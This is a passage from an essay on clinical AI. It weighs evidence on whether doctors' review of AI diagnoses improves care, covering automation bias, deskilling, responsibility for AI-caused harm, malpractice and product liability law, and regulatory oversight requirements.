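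A right to a diagnosis made by a person without AI is harder to justify. A competent adult can refuse any test, including an AI reading of a scan. But if the hospital has to provide a specialist instead, other patients may wait longer. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 patients and 11 cardiologists in the Netherlands about an algorithm that identifies people unlikely to have coronary artery disease. Many in both groups doubted that a low-risk result would reassure patients enough to go without a scan. A hospital could reasonably offer the scan to patients with worrying symptoms but not to those whose only reason for wanting it is a dislike of algorithms.

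Other patients may want to avoid the doctor, perhaps because they are embarrassed or think the system is better. They can already ask a chatbot their questions, but they cannot expect a surgeon to operate because of an AI system's output without making her own judgement.

For some people, the alternative to AI is no care at all. Bracic and colleagues mention a system, operated by a technician, that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, without a specialist. Suppose that 100 people in a rural district have the disease, but only 40 ever see a specialist. If specialists detect 95 per cent of the cases they see, they will find 38. If a machine at the local clinic examines 90 of the 100 and detects 85 per cent, it will find about 77. These invented numbers show how a less accurate service can help more people if it reaches more of them.

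The benefit could disappear if the health service used the machine to justify closing the specialist clinic, because the people the machine identifies would still need treatment. AI-only care could also become a lower tier if poorer patients had only the machine while richer ones also had a doctor to explain their options and hear their complaints. The richer patients would also get more accurate diagnoses only if doctors corrected the machine's mistakes more often than they overruled it when it was right.

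## Does a doctor's review of the AI's output make care safer?

A doctor's review of an AI system's output makes the final answers more accurate only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces by overruling right answers. That depends on how accurate the system is, how much she can check and how well she judges when to trust it.

### A simple model of review

Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. The reviewer spoils a share *f* of its right outputs and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. The final accuracy is then:

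**a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c**

The first part covers the correct outputs she leaves alone, and the second covers the wrong outputs she fixes. Review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which means c/f must exceed a/(1 − a).

The table shows the author's calculations for a reviewer who changes 3 per cent of right outputs to wrong ones and corrects 40 per cent of wrong outputs. She is about 13 times as likely to correct an output that is wrong as to make a mistake in one that is right.

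| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after her review | c/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.6% | 4 |
| 90% | 91.3% | 9 |
| 95% | 94.2% | 19 |
| 99% | 96.4% | 99 |

The doctor's review stops helping once the system is right about 93 per cent of the time. She is just as careful with a more accurate system, but she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she might change to wrong ones.

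Accuracy counts all errors equally, but some medical errors do more harm than others. If the system is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, this reviewer corrects 20 of its 50 mistakes and adds 28 or 29 of her own. Patients could still be better off if most of the mistakes she corrects are missed heart attacks and most of those she adds are unnecessary blood tests. In this example, review reduces total harm if the mistakes she corrects are on average more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the ones she introduces.

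The value of *c* depends heavily on whether the doctor can check the answer independently, as a dermatologist can with a biopsy. If she overrules yes-or-no predictions with no idea which ones are wrong, *c* equals *f*. She then lowers the accuracy of any system that is right more than half the time.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The study found little support for the idea that a person and a computer together outperform either alone, which many specialists in medical computing had expected. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*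 (2026) calls this idea the fundamental theorem of their field.

If a doctor has to make the decision anyway, the first figure is the relevant one, and it shows that AI would probably help her. The second is relevant if the hospital could let the AI decide alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone. Adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse when the AI was better.

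One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. By the formula above, participants must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes about birds, and changed at least 5 per cent of its right answers about hotel reviews to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, though their analysis didn't test this.

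Most of the 106 experiments were not medical, and the results varied greatly. Having the AI explain its output or state its confidence made no significant difference.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 physicians on written medical cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians decided for themselves what to ask GPT-4 rather than reviewing its finished answers, and one proposed explanation for the result is that they had little practice in choosing what to ask.

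Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), therefore built a more structured version of GPT-4. The clinician and the model each analysed a case, and the model then wrote a comparison of their views. The 70 clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the model analysed the case first and 82 per cent when they did, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, but its lead over the clinicians who used it was not statistically significant. This better way of working together removed most of the gap that Goh and Gallo had found.

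Among the clinicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the model's analysis. The model was in effect reviewing the doctors' answers, but not independently. In a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's own diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them first, compared with 3 per cent when it had not.

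Wider reviews of clinical studies reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. This is evidence against the proposal that hospitals should make doctors commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice.

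On language models specifically, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy. Doctors with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as doctors without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the models helped or hurt. Two studies that combined diagnosis and treatment in one score found a gain of about 5 percentage points. The models also improved the quality of medical notes, but about 26 to 36 per cent of the notes contained factual errors, which a reviewer would have to find.

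### Breast screening and pooled opinions

The best evidence for doctors and AI working together comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), which suggests that AI-supported reading was not missing dangerous tumours.

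This trial is much stronger evidence than any study of written cases, because it followed women until missed cancers had time to appear. It supports having radiologists read mammograms with AI rather than without it. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

A study of pooled diagnoses comes closer to measuring what doctors add. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes how Nikolas Zöller and colleagues gave several language models more than 2,100 short written cases that doctors had already tried to solve. They then combined the doctors' and models' answers mathematically. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When the models failed, doctors often had the right answer.

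The advantage was largest for open-ended questions with many possible answers. This makes sense because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while a puzzling illness has hundreds of possible wrong diagnoses. If a doctor and a model name the same rare disease without seeing each other's answers, they are unlikely to have done so by mistake.

The mixed groups in this study may have done so well because no doctor had to decide whether to believe a model. Doctors who work with AI often do worse than the AI alone. They know things that the models miss, but a doctor who sees a model's answer before making the final decision may reject a good answer or abandon her own correct one. The groups were simulated, though, and hospitals seldom have several doctors free to diagnose each patient separately.

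### Automation bias

The formula's *c* is low if doctors accept wrong outputs without enough scrutiny, a tendency known as automation bias. Qazi and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

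Physicians who received the planted errors had a mean score of 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group did, they were right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, so some physicians avoided the errors by not looking at its advice.

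Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor who receives a false laboratory result or a mistaken note from a colleague will also make worse diagnoses, but this doesn't show that she has a special bias towards laboratories or colleagues. This is a good objection to how the researchers interpret their result. To show that physicians trust AI too much, a trial would have to give another group the same errors from a textbook or a colleague and compare the two groups.

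A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes needs to know how many they catch, even if they would be just as likely to miss a colleague's. The trial suggests that training alone will not enable doctors to catch nearly all of the system's mistakes. However, it had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time. Current models probably make fewer mistakes on such cases, and doctors might be less alert to rare errors than to frequent ones.

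### Deskilling in colonoscopy

Reviewers can also get worse at the task itself by relying on a machine to do it, which is called deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors there found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

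That drop is worrying, but the study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas did not clearly change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by waiting for highlights that no longer appeared.

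A Norwegian follow-up study did not find that using AI made doctors less skilled. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI, but their rate after it was removed did not differ significantly from their rate before they had it.

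The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were alternating between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result also does not rule out a substantial fall. By the author's calculation, its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

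The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day. If reliance on AI led the reviewer in the first example to correct 30 per cent of its mistakes instead of 40, her review would stop helping once the AI was 91 per cent accurate, rather than 93. Deskilling therefore weakens the case for review as a safeguard. It also makes a hospital more vulnerable if the system fails and the doctors have to manage alone.

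### The case against keeping doctors in the loop

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models already match or outperform doctors at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic diseases.
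2. The gap will probably grow, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. A doctor who reviews the output to correct errors will therefore probably make care worse.

If they are right, requiring a doctor to approve every output would eventually harm patients. They expect autonomous AI, which acts without a clinician approving each case, to be ready for some and perhaps many kinds of medical work by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

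Emanuel explained the fourth step in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). He said that if AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, doctors who try to correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The formula supports this. At that accuracy, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the mistakes must spoil fewer than one in 2,500 right answers to reduce errors overall. Few people are that restrained, and algorithm aversion makes such restraint even less likely.

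Emanuel's example is correct for a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate, but no study described here shows a system diagnosing real patients with anything close to that accuracy. In Boston, o1's diagnosis was right or nearly right for about 67 per cent of emergency patients at triage. At that level, a reviewer only needs to be more than about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one for the review to improve accuracy.

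The evidence for the first step is also uneven. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset. In another, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 trial with real patients is more convincing. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

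Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the analyses by Vaccaro and by Liu for the third step. Both show that teams often fail to beat the better partner. But epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that their article dismisses an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The experiments in Vaccaro's analysis are older still. Emanuel and his co-authors could plausibly reply that how people treat advice changes more slowly than the models do. But Everett's trial shows that the way a doctor and a model work together can make a large difference even with the same model family.

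Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his son Neal is Curai's chief executive. This is a good reason to look closely at which studies they left out, though it does not make the argument wrong. The article concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that models can still fail unpredictably.

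### Replies from doctors

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that the article measures the wrong thing. He says hospitals spent decades learning that better performance on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, does not always leave patients better off. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI advice improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans but did not lower the rate of treatment failure.

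His general point is right, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar one, that the superiority of AI "remains unproven" in real medicine. The Kenyan trial is a weaker example than Ranji suggests, because its result did not rule out a modest benefit. The clinicians also often did not follow the AI's advice, so Emanuel could cite the same trial as a case of people wasting good advice.

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a broader view of the doctor's role. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" because medicine is the care of people. He doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The AMA's framework, which it published that week with the Digital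 Medicine Society, makes physicians responsible for balancing risks given each patient's circumstances and goals.

Whyte's question about chest pain relies on what patients want now, and many would change their minds if a system saved more lives. The AMA also has an interest here, since it represents doctors, whose work is at stake. The AMA's point about goals is much stronger and exposes a weakness in the formula. Suppose a system recommends surgery for the teacher with throat cancer, and her doctor changes this to radiotherapy because the teacher wants to keep her voice. A study that scored treatment plans against a fixed answer would conclude that the doctor replaced a correct plan with a wrong one.

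That argument supports a doctor's role in choosing treatment with the patient, but it doesn't show that she should be able to overrule the system on whether the patient has cancer. A hospital could separate the two decisions.

### Where each side has the better evidence

Emanuel and his co-authors have the stronger argument when a doctor has the same written information as a more accurate system and cannot check its answer. She then has little to rely on except her own judgement, which is wrong more often than the system's. Most of the experiments put doctors in this position. The same reasoning applies to a geneticist who distrusts a well-calibrated variant score but has no other evidence about the variant.

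However, a doctor who has examined the patient can correct errors that someone reading only the notes would miss, so her *c* could be much higher in a clinic than in an experiment with written cases. This favours the AMA's position for emergency care and most first visits, but it is an inference from how the experiments worked, and a trial could prove it wrong.

The evidence does not show that a doctor's review generally makes care safer, or that it generally makes care worse. AI advice usually helps doctors, so a hospital choosing only between doctors with and without it should normally use it. Whether to remove the doctor is a separate decision, and for most medical tasks nobody has yet compared how patients fare with AI alone and with AI under a doctor's review. The insulin trial shows that care by AI alone is possible for some narrow tasks, as does the testing of an autonomous system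 for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez reports that this system detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of people without the disease.

A hospital could measure *f* and *c* for its own reviewers by recording the system's output before anyone changes it and later checking whether that output and the reviewer's final diagnosis were correct. This takes many patients when the system is accurate. The hospital would need about 5,300 patients whose true diagnosis it eventually learned to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that review had lowered accuracy from 95 to 94.2 per cent, as in the first example.

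## Who is responsible when advice that nobody could check causes harm?

However well a hospital measures its reviewers, they will miss some of the AI system's mistakes. Suppose the system labels a mole harmless, a doctor accepts the label, and the mole turns out to be a melanoma that has spread. The patient's family will want to know why this happened, whether anyone is to blame, and who will pay for her care, and the answers may involve different people.

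### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she knew, or could have known, that her action could cause it, and had enough control to prevent it. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, describes how opacity can weaken both conditions. Neither the doctor nor the developers could see how the system arrived at "harmless", so they could not tell where it had gone wrong or correct it.

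Both conditions are still partly met, though. The doctor didn't know the system had made a mistake in this case, but she knew it could, and she could have found out how often it misses melanomas. She could also have ordered a biopsy anyway.

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody has enough control over some machines to be responsible for what they do. Normally the maker's instructions determine who is responsible. If a candle burns down a house in ordinary use, its owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thought this would not work for machines that change their own rules as they learn, because no manual can list everything they will do. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor.

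Matthias's medical example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame the programmer for the distress and expense of a false alarm. He also argued that an expert could not check every result, because the program was meant for places that had no expert.

This example is a poor fit for his argument because the designers knew about the false alarms and chose to accept them, so it is fair to ask them to defend that choice. Many medical programs also do not learn while in use. AlphaMissense's published scores, for example, are fixed, so researchers can test them before a laboratory relies on them. For such programs, any gap in responsibility covers only mistakes that careful testing would have missed.

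Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Giubilini describes Daniel Tigard's argument that people who use an opaque tool are accountable for that choice, just as people already hold doctors responsible for their own opaque judgements. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, cite a comparison from this debate in which owners are responsible for damage their pets cause, even when they could not control the animal. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reply that such arguments take too much for granted, because the fact that a doctor met the current standard of care does not show that the standard is good enough.

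Giubilini does not take a side, but he thinks the dispute is about what doctors owe their patients, with or without AI. People who see no responsibility gap must believe a doctor owes an answer even for harm that was not her fault. Those who see a gap must believe she owes more than using the most accurate tool, and they should say what else she owes, perhaps a minimum level of accuracy.

### Blame, explanation and repair

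A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Giubilini takes an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver should still apologise to the family and explain what happened. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that someone who opens a door and breaks a vase behind it owes no such explanation, because he had no duty to guard against breaking vases. A doctor does have a duty to protect her patients, so, like the driver, she owes an explanation if she harms one through no fault of her own.

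Große (2026), in *Responsibility Beyond the Black Box*, applies this to an AI stethoscope that misclassifies a heart murmur. The mistake does not reveal a flaw in the doctor's character, but she must be able to justify using the device, which she can do by citing its tested reliability.

The duty to repair harm is separate from blame for causing it. For example, an insurer can pay without having done anything wrong. Repair includes paying for the patient's care and preventing the same mistake from harming someone else.

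Suppose a laboratory classifies a variant as likely pathogenic, partly because of an opaque score, and a woman has her ovaries removed. Later evidence shows the variant is harmless. The table gives the author's view of the responsibility each party could bear.

| | Deserves blame if | Can explain | Can help repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | She presented the result as certain | Why she recommended surgery | Follow-up care |
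| Laboratory | It used thresholds it knew were unreliable for this gene | Which program, version and other evidence it used | Corrected reports for other patients |
| Hospital | It chose the laboratory without checking its quality | How it chose and monitored the service | Compensation and safer procedures |
| Developer | It concealed known errors | How it trained and tested the program | Compensation, warnings and a better model |

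None of the four parties in the table can explain why the program gave this variant a high score. If all four were careful, nobody deserves blame, but they still owe the woman the explanations they can give, and somebody should help repair the harm. Medicine had blameless accidents long before AI, but it would be worse if each party sent her to the next one for an explanation or help.

Bleher and Braun call the spread of responsibility among several parties "diffusion" and argue that gaps in responsibility arise when people manage it badly. In German hospitals, the head physician is legally responsible for the department, management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can also sue the attending physician personally. A hospital that buys an AI system could reduce confusion by agreeing with the developer in advance who will investigate errors and who will pay.

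### The moral crumple zone

Without such an agreement, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of its human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which was full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored a recurring fault and engineers had designed a control room that misled its users.

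Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

*Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that the usual arrangement, in which a doctor approves AI outputs, may reduce her role to a "sense check" on the system while leaving her legally accountable for the decision.

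*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes how such harm could arise in an ordinary appointment. An endocrinologist sees a nodule on a patient's thyroid ultrasound and thinks it is a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If she overrides it and the tool was right, the patient will have lost time and she may be liable for the delay.

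These risks may not be equal for the doctor. Suppose, with invented figures, that she sees 100 such nodules and five are cancers. If she overrides every warning, five patients are diagnosed late and have a reason to sue. If she accepts every warning, 95 patients have a needless biopsy, but few are likely to sue over a precaution. A doctor who fears lawsuits will therefore order the biopsies, even when her judgement is good. Her review then no longer filters out the tool's false alarms, which was one of its purposes.

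Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring clinicians to review AI outputs shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. This complaint is fair when a doctor cannot check the output. The endocrinologist can check it by ordering a biopsy, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for deciding whether this patient needs one, but not for the tool's overall rate of false alarms, which she did not choose and cannot measure from her own patients.

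*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that hospitals and developers may need to share accountability, because they can monitor many cases at once, while a doctor under time pressure sees only her own.

### Can a doctor hand over responsibility for the outcome?

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must keep some responsibility however accurate AI becomes (summarised in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that someone must answer for that choice. A clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

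Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. Much of what hospitals call oversight does not meet this standard. A doctor who approves 200 outputs in an afternoon without any way to check them may be legally responsible for them, but by this standard she does not own those decisions.

Having a stake can also make a doctor's decisions worse. The endocrinologist may order a needless biopsy because she would have to answer for a missed cancer. Whether accountability improves care therefore depends on what people hold doctors accountable for.

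Autonomous AI is a harder test of their view, because no clinician reasons about each case. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue against fully automated systems in medicine, partly because only humans can be moral agents. The American College of Physicians is less strict. According to epocrates, it wants autonomous AI to be rare, to make only simple, low-risk decisions, and to always allow someone to bring in a clinician.

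People decide to install an autonomous system, set its limits and keep it running, and they can answer for those decisions. A machine's inability to bear responsibility therefore does not show that a doctor must approve every output. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, has accepted liability for the test's diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. This provides for compensation, and the company can explain how it tested the system. But the company cannot help a patient decide whether an operation is worth the risk to her sight. Parsons and Rodman's argument is therefore strong for treatment decisions that depend on a patient's goals, but much weaker for a screening test with a narrow purpose.

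### Malpractice and the standard of care

In most countries, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. A wrong diagnosis alone is not enough. Berz (2026) explains the English rules in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Under the *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

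Berz argues that a doctor does not have to follow an AI system merely because it is more accurate on average. It may be better than the average doctor but not better than this one, or it may do badly for patients like hers. In Berz's view, a duty to follow the system could arise if:

- regulators have approved it and the doctor is using it for its intended purpose;
- a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it;
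- the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation.

A doctor who departs from such a recommendation would then have to justify her decision. If she follows an endorsed system and it is wrong, she has usually acted reasonably, unless she ignored its stated limits or other evidence about the patient. When the stakes are high and she cannot find a reason for the system's recommendation, Berz thinks she may have to investigate further.

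The third condition is the weakest part of this proposal. Berz suggests that heat maps and SHAP values could provide the understanding it requires, but they have the weaknesses described earlier. A court that relied on them might criticise a doctor for ignoring a plausible but misleading explanation. It would do better to ask how often the system had been right about similar patients and what other evidence the doctor had.

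No appellate court appears to have ruled on whether a doctor was negligent for following or rejecting an opaque system's diagnosis, so Berz reasons from older cases. In *Keefe*, the court viewed an injured worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court declined to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. If a hospital must keep an AI system's logs and deletes them, a court might therefore hold the missing evidence against the hospital, though the patient would still have to prove her case.

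In the United States, jurors often decide whether a doctor was negligent. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four versions, in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more leniently if she had accepted advice to give standard care than if she had rejected it. When the system recommended unusual treatment, they were not similarly lenient if she rejected the advice and gave standard care.

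This contradicts the common assumption that doctors are always safer ignoring unusual AI advice. But people reading a short scenario online do not hear from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. In some countries, court-appointed experts also have more influence than lay jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore extended the research across countries in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, and also concluded that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability. If doctors come to believe this, they will have another reason to accept AI advice they doubt.

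### Suing the developer

A patient may also be able to sue the company that made the system. Product liability usually depends on whether a product was defective, rather than whether its maker was careless, but courts in the United States have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Makers of drugs and medical devices can also usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. If courts apply that rule to AI, the doctor's presence will help shield the developer from liability, much as Toro-Tobon and colleagues fear.

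The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive allows claims for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for some damage to property and data. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

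Patients must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This should help patients harmed by opaque systems, since they could not find the fault by examining the model's weights.

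Not everyone harmed by an AI system will be able to get compensation under the directive. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a company accurately states that its system misses 5 per cent of melanomas, a patient whose melanoma it missed may find it hard to show a defect. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it.

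The directive does not treat information as a product, and a laboratory's interpretation of a genetic variant is a service. A patient might therefore have a claim under the directive against the developer of diagnostic software, but only a negligence claim against a laboratory that misread a published table of scores. Claims under the directive also normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A person born from an embryo transferred in 2027 on the basis of a faulty heart disease score would be a young adult when the longer period ended.

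### Paying without finding fault

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. New Zealand has had such a scheme for treatment injuries since 2005. Matthias noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Berz thinks targeted no-fault schemes might be better than extending negligence law to cover AI, where opacity makes it impractical to work out who caused the harm.

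Such a scheme would have helped the patient whose melanoma the system missed, because she would have had to show only that the missed diagnosis had harmed her, not that the program was defective or the doctor careless. The doctor would also have less reason to order needless biopsies out of fear of a lawsuit. But if taxpayers funded the scheme, developers would save no money by making their systems safer.

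Developer liability gives companies that incentive, but a patient may wait years for a judgment, and a small company may be bankrupt by then. A levy on developers could combine some of the advantages of both approaches. If a system seriously harms one in 2,000 patients and the average payment is £100,000, the levy would be £50 per patient, before administrative costs. A competitor whose system harmed patients half as often would pay £25 per patient.

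To set the levy, the fund would need to know how often each system causes harm, so hospitals and developers would have to report errors and keep each system's outputs. The fund could use the same records to explain to patients what went wrong, which a payment alone would not do.

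## What human oversight do laws and regulators require?

Regulators try to prevent harm to patients before compensation is needed, often by requiring a person to oversee the AI system. In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a program's advice also helps determine whether a regulator reviews the program at all.

### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise health professionals. A program escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

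- it does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from measuring instruments;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or advises a health professional, not a patient;
- it enables her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

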